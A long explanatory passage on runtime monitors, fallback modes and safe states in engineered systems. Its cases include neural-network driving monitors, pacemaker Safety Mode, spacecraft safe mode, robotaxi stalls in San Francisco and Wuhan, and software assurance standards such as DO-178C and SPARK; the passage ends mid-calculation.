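Engineers cannot check a large neural network line by line, so many researchers now propose surrounding it with a runtime monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network outputs an action for the vehicle, and the monitor either passes it to the controls or blocks it. The backup can be less capable than the network. For example, it might only be able to stay in lane and stop, even if the network can drive across a city.

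The monitor still needs correct information. If the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same network, the monitor has no distance to use in its braking rule. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to such shared faults in learned components. In its design, the learned and safety-critical parts therefore cooperate on perception, before any controller chooses a command.

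*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a learned model even less authority. The model predicts the results of several possible actions and ranks them, but fixed rules remove any action that breaks the robot's limits. If no action remains, the robot tries to stop, then to back out, then to plan again, and finally asks a person for help. In 600 simulated runs, adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the rules alone.

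The three researchers, who work for a robot company, acknowledge that the protection holds only if the rules describe the robot and its surroundings correctly. It may fail with an unexpected load or an obstacle in a blind spot. They also want developers to report how often a robot falls back, because constant stops would make even a safe robot useless.

### When the fallback is too weak

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied bad decisions by a driving system's trip planner. In a highway simulator, they made the planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste so much of the fuel budget that the car could no longer finish. These faults can occur without a collision, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of them. The car completed 44% of its trips, the same as with no monitor.

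Their own monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. If it predicts that the car will enter a dangerous state or become unable to complete its trip, it rejects the command, and a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Over 108 runs per method, this raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, with a neural network choosing the commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

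Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 runs that had failed despite the new monitor. A run could belong to several categories:

| Finding | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The fallback activated but was not enough | 30 |
| Driving safety failed | 24 |
| Traffic was dense | 21 |
| The monitor detected the fault late or not at all | 9 |
| The car entered a restricted area | 6 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the fallback activated about five times per run on average, so it may also have activated in many successful runs. The nine late or missed detections are more informative. In the other 21 failures, the researchers classified the monitor as having detected the problem in time, so perfect detection could have prevented at most nine failures.

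In tests with different prediction lengths, a monitor that predicted only one step ahead detected 97% of the faults, but the car completed 52% of its trips. Predicting four steps ahead lowered detection to 86% and raised trip completion to 72%. Tsai and Hariri explain that a short prediction leads to many interventions that come too late to save the trip.

The design also departs from the Simplex rule because the monitor checks whether the trip is still possible, but not whether this fallback could complete it. A fallback that stays in lane and slows down cannot plan a new route to a missed checkpoint, and in dense traffic slowing down may not even prevent a collision. Tsai and Hariri recommend a stronger fallback that can replan the trip. Their results come from one simulator, with faults placed where they would do the most damage, so the percentages are weak evidence about real roads.

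### A pacemaker with a simple backup

A simpler backup is not necessarily safer, although engineers often assume it is because it contains fewer bugs. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers are an example. They have a basic backup called Safety Mode, because a pacemaker cannot simply stop if the patient's heart depends on it.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Pacemaker Recall*, a pacemaker enters Safety Mode after three power-on resets within 48 hours. It can never leave that mode, so a surgeon has to replace it.

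Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces the resets to the battery. In about 13% of the family, all built before September 2018, differences in assembly could raise the battery's internal resistance late in its life. When such a pacemaker sends data by radio or does other work that uses a lot of power, the voltage can briefly fall too low, and the device resets. After three such resets in two days, the pacemaker switches permanently to Safety Mode, although its computer may be working normally.

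Safety Mode has fixed settings. It paces at 72.5 beats a minute and uses the pacemaker's metal case as one of its two electrical contacts. Using the case as a contact makes the pacemaker more likely to pick up signals from nearby muscles. A pacemaker holds back its pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat, so if it mistakes muscle activity for a heartbeat, it can hold back a pulse that the patient needs. Many patients have enough heart rhythm of their own to tolerate this for a while, but the pause can be fatal for a patient who depends on the pacemaker.

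The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* reports four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem as of 18 March 2026. Boston Scientific says the most common outcome is an operation to replace the device early, but the FDA does not say how many of the injuries were such operations.

Neither the FDA nor Boston Scientific blames a bug in Safety Mode. Its fixed settings have the advantage that corrupted memory cannot change them, but they do not suit every patient, and for some patients Safety Mode could not provide the one function they needed. It also runs on the same weak battery as the normal mode and uses more power.

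A better response to these resets is to turn off the function that causes them. Boston Scientific did this in August 2025 with new software that turns off one type of radio link when the battery's resistance gets too high. The update had faults, including one where a nearby magnet could make the device misread the battery test and turn off the link unnecessarily. The company released a second update in March 2026 to correct this, but the FDA warns that in some patients, communication through a wand during a clinic visit can still trigger Safety Mode.

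## Bringing the whole vehicle to a safe condition

A backup such as the pacemaker's Safety Mode keeps a machine working after a failure, but a vehicle then has to reach a condition that it can hold until help comes. What that condition must provide depends on the machine:

| Machine | What it has to keep | Safe condition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Power, a moderate temperature and radio contact | Solar panels facing the Sun, instruments off | Two weeks or more |
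| Delivery drone | Lift and balance until it is on the ground | Hovering, flying home or landing | Minutes in the air, much longer on the ground |
| Driverless car | Distance from other traffic and a way out for passengers | Stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or somewhere safer further on | Depends on the traffic |
| Walking robot | Balance and its grip on any load | Kneeling or sitting, with the load set down | Until someone collects it |

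A drone has fewer options the longer it waits, because hovering drains its battery. Suppose the delivery drone loses its radio link 3 kilometres from home with 6 minutes of battery left. At 10 metres per second, the flight home takes 5 minutes, so the drone can hover for up to a minute in case the link returns. Against a headwind of 4 metres per second, the same flight takes more than 8 minutes, so the drone has to land nearby straight away.

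A walking robot may fall if it halts. Suppose a humanoid robot's weight is centred 90 centimetres above the floor, and its joints lock while it is leaning 2 degrees. If it topples like a weight on a stick, the lean reaches 30 degrees in about one second. The leg motors therefore have to keep running until the robot has stepped, knelt or sat down.

### Spacecraft safe mode

The details of safe mode vary between spacecraft, but a typical sequence on one with solar panels is:

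1. A monitor detects a fault that smaller responses, such as switching to a spare sensor, have not cured.
2. The software cancels the stored command sequence, because later commands may rely on the part that failed.
3. It switches off the instruments and anything else the spacecraft can do without.
4. It finds the Sun with simple sensors and turns the solar panels towards it.
5. Heaters keep the batteries and fuel lines within their temperature limits.
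6. The radio changes to a low data rate, often through an antenna with a wide beam that needs less accurate pointing.
7. The spacecraft waits while engineers on Earth find the cause and restore its functions one by one.

Waiting is safe only if the spacecraft's path is safe. A probe that has to brake into orbit around Mars may be moving at about 5 kilometres per second. When Curiosity landed, a signal took 28 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back. In that time, a probe at that speed would travel about 8,400 kilometres and pass the planet before an answer arrived. Engineers therefore suspend safe mode during an orbit insertion or landing, or change it so that the software repairs what it can and returns to the planned sequence.

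NASA's New Horizons probe used both kinds of response in July 2015. A timing flaw in its command sequence sent it into safe mode ten days before its flyby of Pluto, and engineers had it working normally again three days later. For the flyby, the team used an "encounter mode" in which the software would handle a fault and resume observations instead of waiting for help. A signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so waiting for instructions would have used up the most valuable part of the flyby.

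Even then, continuing is not always better. In December 2010, Japan's Akatsuki probe began a 12-minute engine burn to enter orbit around Venus. After about two and a half minutes the probe swung off course, and its software stopped the engine and entered a safe state, so Akatsuki missed Venus. But a longer burn might not have worked either, because a blocked valve had upset the engine's fuel mixture and probably damaged it. The probe survived, and five years later it entered orbit using its small thrusters.

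### How Mars Global Surveyor lost power

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had been in space for almost ten years when fault protection put it into an orientation that it could not survive. NASA's internal review board reported the sequence in April 2007:

1. In June 2006, engineers sent an update for the direction in which the main antenna should point in an emergency. The update went to the wrong memory address. It corrupted that direction and also disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement.
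2. On 2 November, a routine command drove a panel against its mechanical stop.
3. Fault protection responded by turning the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight.
4. The battery overheated. The power software took this for overcharging and stopped charging it.
5. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and the spacecraft probably lost power within about 12 hours.

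The spacecraft could not report its condition to the ground because its emergency antenna direction was corrupted. It had lost power, temperature control and radio contact while in a state meant to protect them.

Each response made sense by itself, because a spacecraft with a jammed panel should stop what it is doing and overcharging can destroy a battery. However, the safety response did not check that the new orientation was thermally safe. The board found that the operations team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures could not catch the mistake.

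A small power shortage can end a safe state. Suppose a spacecraft in safe mode uses 200 watts and spends 40 minutes of each two-hour orbit in shadow. Its batteries supply 133 watt-hours per orbit. If they regain only 100 watt-hours in sunlight, a reserve of 200 watt-hours lasts six orbits, or 12 hours. Every system might work throughout a one-orbit test, so engineers need to test whether the batteries end each orbit as full as they began it, including after plausible faults.

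### Where a car should stop

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the minimal risk condition in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a car park several streets away.

Stopping in the lane is simplest, because it takes little more than working brakes, but it shifts much of the danger to the traffic behind. Suppose a driver approaches the stopped car at 30 metres per second, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver covers 45 metres before braking and needs another 75 metres to stop, a total of 120 metres. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 22 metres per second, or 79 kilometres an hour.

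A car that must drive on to a better place to stop needs most of its sensing, computing, steering and braking to survive a fault, while a car that only has to stop needs less. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, therefore treat the response to a fault as part of the vehicle's design. They also check sensor coverage in each direction, because a car might keep enough sensors overall but have none that cover the lane it must cross to reach the shoulder. Their example vehicle is synthetic, so it illustrates the method without showing what a real car needs.

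Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard. A car that pauses in moving traffic, where a human driver would not, might still meet the definition. An SAE level 4 system handles its own failures within set conditions, whereas a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith would arguably put a car that pauses like this while it waits for remote help at level 3.

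A workable rule would require the vehicle to make the safest stop it can with the equipment that still works. This would prohibit a car with no faults from waiting in a junction. A fixed rule such as "never stop in a traffic lane" would be too strict, because a car with failed steering may have no alternative.

### What the rules require in 2026

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, lists the approval rules as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

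A drafting proposal from May, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Smith had regretted that SAE might make a similar change. The effect of the new term depends on the requirements attached to it, though "mitigated" sounds weaker because almost any stop lowers some risk.

UN Regulation 157, an older and more specific rule, covers automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car can start a minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

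The United States had no federal safety law for automated vehicles in May 2026. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, describes a bill to create one as still a draft. States set their own conditions. California's 2018 rules required a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system failed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced a broad revision of these rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

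The revision adds a duty for whole fleets when emergency officials electronically close an area to automated vehicles. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that, within two minutes of receiving the order, a company must direct its fleet to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the direction stays in effect for as long as the official specifies. However, the direction will not move a car that has lost its data link or is waiting for a person's approval.

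China has drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses this weakness. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, the draft submitted for approval in June requires the car's own system to control the vehicle sensibly when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

### Cruise and the pullover after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

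According to the official recall record, Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore commanded the car to pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 cars. Cruise estimated that without the new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

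Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape between two cars, because it clears the lane. It is dangerous if the software does not know where everyone is. The order of the checks therefore matters:

```cpp
Stop chooseStop(const Car& car, const Road& road) {
    if (car.hasCollided && !car.areaConfirmedClear)
        return STAY_HERE;              // someone may be under the car
    if (!car.steeringWorks)
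        return STOP_IN_LANE;
    if (car.canReach(road.nextParking))
        return PARK;
    if (car.canReach(road.shoulder))
        return SHOULDER;
    return STOP_IN_LANE;
}
```

The first test helps only if losing track of a person counts as "not confirmed clear". Software that assumes an undetected pedestrian is absent would pass the test and start the pullover.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise disputed the DMV's account of what it had disclosed but later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators that left out the dragging.

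### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the answer.

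Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency answered two weeks later on behalf of the city's emergency services, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
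| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to encounter dark signals, without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a fire |
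| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about automated vehicles peak |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company recorded as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and Waymo says it would have to review each one to tell whether the help was necessary. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

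The queue for emergency services was as damaging as the one for the cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the 2 hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. SFMTA also reports that a Waymo car held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes.

Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, is credible. Before the company published it, Smith had considered several other explanations, including a loss of mobile data and advice that the cars' software did not follow. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. But the backlog cannot explain all of the disruption, because a Waymo car obstructed firefighters at the substation more than two hours before the surge. The company's filing also omits the number of requests and the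 response times, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the disruption the backlog caused.

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars' software more context and reduces requests. An internal alert also warned staff when requests about dark signals rose suddenly. At a city hearing in March, the company described more training for hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

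Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already given a rough version of that ratio, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

### A worked example of the backlog

As an invented example, suppose 50 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 3,000 an hour in total. On an ordinary day, a fleet of 1,000 cars sends far fewer requests than that. In a blackout, each car sends one every 15 minutes, or 4,000 an hour across the fleet. The backlog then grows by 1,000 requests an hour, so after one hour a new request would wait 20 minutes.

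In practice, the backlog would grow more slowly and then level off, because a car waiting for an answer does not reach another junction. Suppose each car drives for 15 minutes between requests. The staff answer 50 requests a minute, so answering all 1,000 cars takes them 20 minutes. Each car therefore spends 15 of every 20 minutes driving and 5 stopped, so about 250 cars are stopped at any moment.

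| Situation | Average stop | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 staff, 15 minutes of driving between requests | 5 minutes | 250 |
| Each answer takes 2 minutes instead of 1 | 25 minutes | 625 |
| Only 5 minutes of driving between requests | 15 minutes | 750 |
| 70 staff instead of 50 | About 1 minute | 63 |
| 30 minutes of driving between requests | About 1 minute | 32 |

These averages ignore random bunching, which would lengthen the waits, and the effect of the stationary cars on traffic. A congested junction is harder to judge, so requests may become more frequent and take longer to answer. The two middle rows of the table could then apply at the same time.

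Halving the requests works better here than hiring 20 more people, which supports Waymo's choice of fix. It also works immediately, while extra staff help only if they are at their desks when the power fails. Using Waymo's published figures and the invented answering time of one minute, 70 agents would fall behind if each of the 3,000 cars sent a request more often than about once every 43 minutes.

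### The robotaxi outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer counted at least 100 affected cars. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, and local media described people stuck for almost two hours.

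In a preliminary statement, the police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure" and reported no injuries, but gave little detail about the mechanism. According to an article in 凤凰网科技, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a programmed stop in place, and several drivers ran into stationary cars from behind. One passenger said that customer service had mentioned a network fault.

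A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but no published official finding seems to confirm it. A city transport official promised in April to publish the investigation's results. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the changes it had made.

Passengers' accounts of the emergency button also conflict. One told reporters that an agent answered within seconds and let them leave the car. Another, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Both accounts may be true if the lines filled up as more cars stopped.

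China then suspended new permits for automated vehicles, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The suspension kept companies from adding cars, starting pilot projects or entering new cities, but competitors' existing services continued. Bloomberg reported the suspension from unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* notes that Reuters could not verify it at the time. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that permits were available again by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August, although users in one of them waited a long time for a car.

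### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a fleet

Engineers usually judge a stop by what happens to one car, with help available and room for traffic to pass. Suppose each car needs to be retrieved once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a company has 1,000 cars on the road. If the stops are independent, about one car an hour needs retrieval. Ten crews that each take half an hour per car could clear 20 an hour. If one cause stops 100 cars at once, the same crews need five hours, if the stopped cars don't block their way.

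Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the software treats each car's request separately. The cars in a fleet also share remote staff and a hotline, and when these are busy, the work falls on the public. San Francisco's head of emergency management, quoted by Gioino, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

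Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is largely right, because a company can watch the number of waiting cars and stop sending more into the area. But the software also contributed, because it made cars wait for an answer and had no adequate alternative when the answer was late.

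SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission's current round of rule-making. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers topics including exemptions, permits and airports, but has no section on mass stops. The city has the stronger case, because an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, cut mobile networks and increase emergency calls at the same time, and the fleet may be much larger by then.

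Still, stopping when the software is uncertain has a safety benefit, because a stationary car cannot run into cross traffic and a person may recognise something the software has misjudged. If the software would enter a dark junction at the wrong moment once in 10,000 crossings, 7,000 crossings would produce 0.7 dangerous entries on average. A person who checked every crossing and caught nine mistakes in ten would reduce that to 0.07. Cutting the number of checks reduces this protection, so Waymo's fix is safe only if its software judges dark junctions well enough without them. The Cruise crash also shows that a car can do more harm by moving to a better place than by staying where it is.

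A time limit on each request would keep much of the benefit. The car could wait before the junction instead of inside it. If no answer came within a minute, it could cross when its sensors showed a clear gap. Otherwise, it could leave its route and park. The company could stop sending cars into the area once answers took longer than a minute. A car that had lost its data link could follow the same steps, because none of them depends on a reply.

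## What development standards and fault testing contribute

Every fallback adds code to the vehicle, and that code can be wrong too. Some engineers would therefore rather put their effort into software that hardly ever needs a fallback. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Careful development removes almost all coding errors before the vehicle moves.
2. The requirements cover every situation the vehicle will meet.
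3. The hardware keeps its data intact, and inputs stay within their expected ranges.
4. Tests can show that the remaining failures are rare enough.
5. Error handlers have faults of their own, so leaving most of them out removes more risk than it adds.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the programme's engineers had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. The Board instead favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

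### DO-178C at its highest level

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, down to E, for software that cannot affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them.

Many of the objectives concern a chain that runs from requirements through code to tests. For the delivery drone, part of the chain might look like this:

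| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The drone stops its motors after landing |
| High-level software requirement | The software stops the motors within half a second of touchdown |
| Low-level software requirement | Stop all four motors if height is under 5 centimetres, vertical speed is under 0.1 metres per second and the throttle is low |
| Code | One `if` statement |
| Tests | Normal landings, plus abnormal inputs |

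Engineers have to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, so that they can find requirements they haven't implemented and code that has no requirement. They must remove that code unless someone can justify it. Such a trace might have exposed Ariane 5's alignment code, which the rocket did not need after lift-off. But if the team had copied the old requirement along with the old code, the trace would have looked complete.

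The tests also have to exercise the code thoroughly. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the drone's landing decision, four tests are enough, although three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations:

| Height under 5 cm | Speed under 0.1 m/s | Throttle low | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Run |
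| Yes | No | Yes | Run |
| Yes | Yes | No | Run |

The drone over the pond could pass all four tests and still crash, because its fault was a missing check for the code 65,535 and coverage measures only program code that exists.

Robustness tests are more likely to find such a fault. Testers send invalid values, start the software in abnormal conditions, make calculations overrun their time slots and try to force forbidden changes of mode. A tester who sends the largest number the rangefinder can produce will find the drone's fault. But a tester who knows only that heights run from 0 to 12,000 centimetres might try just 12,001, which would not trigger the fault because it fits in the 16-bit integer.

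DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any software level. It takes the system requirements from a separate process. Software engineers have to report any requirements they add so that safety engineers can assess them, but code can still do the wrong thing if it correctly implements a wrong system requirement.

### JPL's 31 rules and 145 reviews

JPL's coding standard is much shorter and covers only how programmers write code. NASA's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011) traces it to ten rules that Holzmann proposed in 2006, which were meant to be easy to remember and easy to check with tools. JPL then studied software problems on earlier missions and accepted a rule into its standard only if the rule addressed a risk seen in those problems and could be checked by a tool.

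Mission-critical code, which on Curiosity meant all the flight software, has to follow 31 rules. For example, every loop needs an upper limit that a tool can verify, and the code must compile without warnings and meet the minimum assertion density. Software that people's lives depend on has to follow up to 89 more rules from MISRA C, a widely used industry standard.

JPL ran four analysis tools on Curiosity's code every night and found surprisingly little overlap in their reports. Between 2008 and 2012, it also held 145 code reviews, which dealt with about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% of these led to changes in the code. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the comments and reports, and the final review overruled them in a third of those cases, which comes to about 1,600 fixes they had not wanted to make.

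These figures show that the comments were useful, but they don't measure how many failures the comments prevented, because a change that silences a harmless warning counts as much as one that prevents a crash. The figures also leave out bugs that nobody reported, including one that caused Curiosity's unexpected reset in November 2013.

Ordinary tests and reviews are weakest at finding errors that depend on timing. If two tasks each perform ten steps, the computer can interleave them in 184,756 orders, and Curiosity's software had 120 tasks. JPL therefore used a model checker called Spin, which searches systematically for an order that breaks a stated rule. JPL found several weaknesses in critical components this way before launch. The components it analysed included the program that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at startup.

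Coding rules cannot prevent mistakes made outside the code. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began when engineers sent an update to the wrong memory address. A tool that checks source code for risky loops or pointers would not have stopped them, although NASA's article uses the loss to show why software needs better checking tools.

### What a SPARK proof covers

SPARK is a restricted version of the Ada language with tools that can prove a program free of arithmetic overflow, division by zero and access outside an array's bounds. Such a proof covers every input the program allows, not just the ones tested.

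For the drone, a programmer might declare the rangefinder's readings like this:

```ada
type Reading is range 0 .. 12_000 with Size => 16;

procedure Store (Raw : Reading; Height : out Integer_16) is
begin
   Height := Integer_16 (Raw);
end Store;
```

SPARK rules out an overflow by proving that every number from 0 to 12,000 lies between −32,768 and 32,767.

The drone can still crash over the pond. SPARK assumes that data from outside the program are valid for their declared type, but the rangefinder can send 65,535, which is outside the declared range. The compiler may also omit the run-time check, because any number in that range fits in the variable that stores the height. The stored height could then become −1, as it did in the original program.

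The declaration should instead include everything the sensor can send:

```ada
type Reading is mod 2**16;             -- 0 .. 65_535

procedure Store (Raw    : Reading;
                 Height : in out Integer_16;
                 Valid  : out Boolean) is
begin
   Valid := Raw <= 12_000;
   if Valid then
      Height := Integer_16 (Raw);      -- otherwise keep the last height
   end if;
end Store;
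```

Without the new `if` statement, SPARK would report that the conversion might fail. Here, the proof helps the programmer find where error handling is missing, but the programmer still has to write it.

The conversion that failed on Ariane 5 would have passed a proof based on Ariane 4's flight path. But the proof would have required someone to write the assumed range into the code, where a reviewer could have compared it with Ariane 5's flight path. The Ariane Board wanted a similar declaration of the operating limits of every mission-critical device.

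Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 2)* gives another example of a hidden assumption. Its author works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. The team wanted to prove that a small demonstration rover's motors had no forward power whenever the rover pointed straight ahead and its sonar reading was below 20.

SPARK could not prove this for the remote-control mode, which changed the motor settings only when it received a new command. At the start, the stored and current commands could both be "none", so the software would leave the motors as they were, and a rover already driving forward would continue towards the obstacle.

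The demonstration rover was safe because its autonomous mode always stopped the motors before handing over, but nobody had written down that the remote-control mode relied on this. The team found that it could either require the motors to be stopped before the handover or give the stored command a special starting value so that the first real command always counted as new.

This is a useful discovery, but the article overstates it by saying that the proof rules out any command that would cause a collision. The proof relates motor commands to sonar readings, so it does not cover a sonar that misses an obstacle or a rover that needs more room to stop. The team also did not prove the property throughout the autonomous mode's forward drive, because the code alone was not enough to establish it there.

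### The Airbus A320 recall

Even correct code can fail if hardware corrupts its data. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that reproduces US accident records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries.

Airbus (2025) announced four weeks later that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a chip, or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) identified the problem only in one type of elevator and aileron computer running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected. The notice links L104 to the "Safety Beyond Standard" programme, so the update that introduced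 the weakness was apparently part of a safety improvement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. In November 2025, the agency had ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, usually by returning to the previous software. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, reports that the recall covered around 6,000 aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft and cost $255 in labour.

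The cause of the dive is less certain than the recall suggests. EASA calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". According to SIDC, Airbus concluded that radiation was the cause after tests on real aircraft components ruled out its other explanations. This is weaker evidence than finding the corrupted data would be. SIDC also notes that there was no burst of solar particles that day and thinks a cosmic ray from beyond the Sun is more likely. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators, says the dive probably occurred while control was switching between computers. If so, the switch may have ended the dive or helped to cause it.

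A software update can make an aircraft more sensitive to radiation by removing a protection or adding unprotected data. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection for its critical data. Daniels helped write DO-178C, but calls this explanation a guess.

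Daniels also describes a protection used for the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit reversed. In 16 bits, the number 4,000 would have these copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Reversed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored correctly | 4,000 | 4,000 | 61,535 |
| One bit flips in copy 1 | 8,096 | 4,000 | 61,535 |
| A fault sets all three to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

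In the second row, the software reverses the third copy back to 4,000, finds that this matches copy 2 and repairs copy 1. In the last row, three ordinary copies would have agreed on the wrong value. With one copy reversed, the software reads 0, 0 and 65,535 and detects the error. It should then reject the value rather than take a majority vote, which would choose 0.

A rough calculation shows why such protection matters. SIDC reports an estimate of about 60 bit errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, when radiation at flying height was nearly ten times normal. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6 per hour. For 100 bytes of critical data, that means:

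6 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0000006 errors per hour

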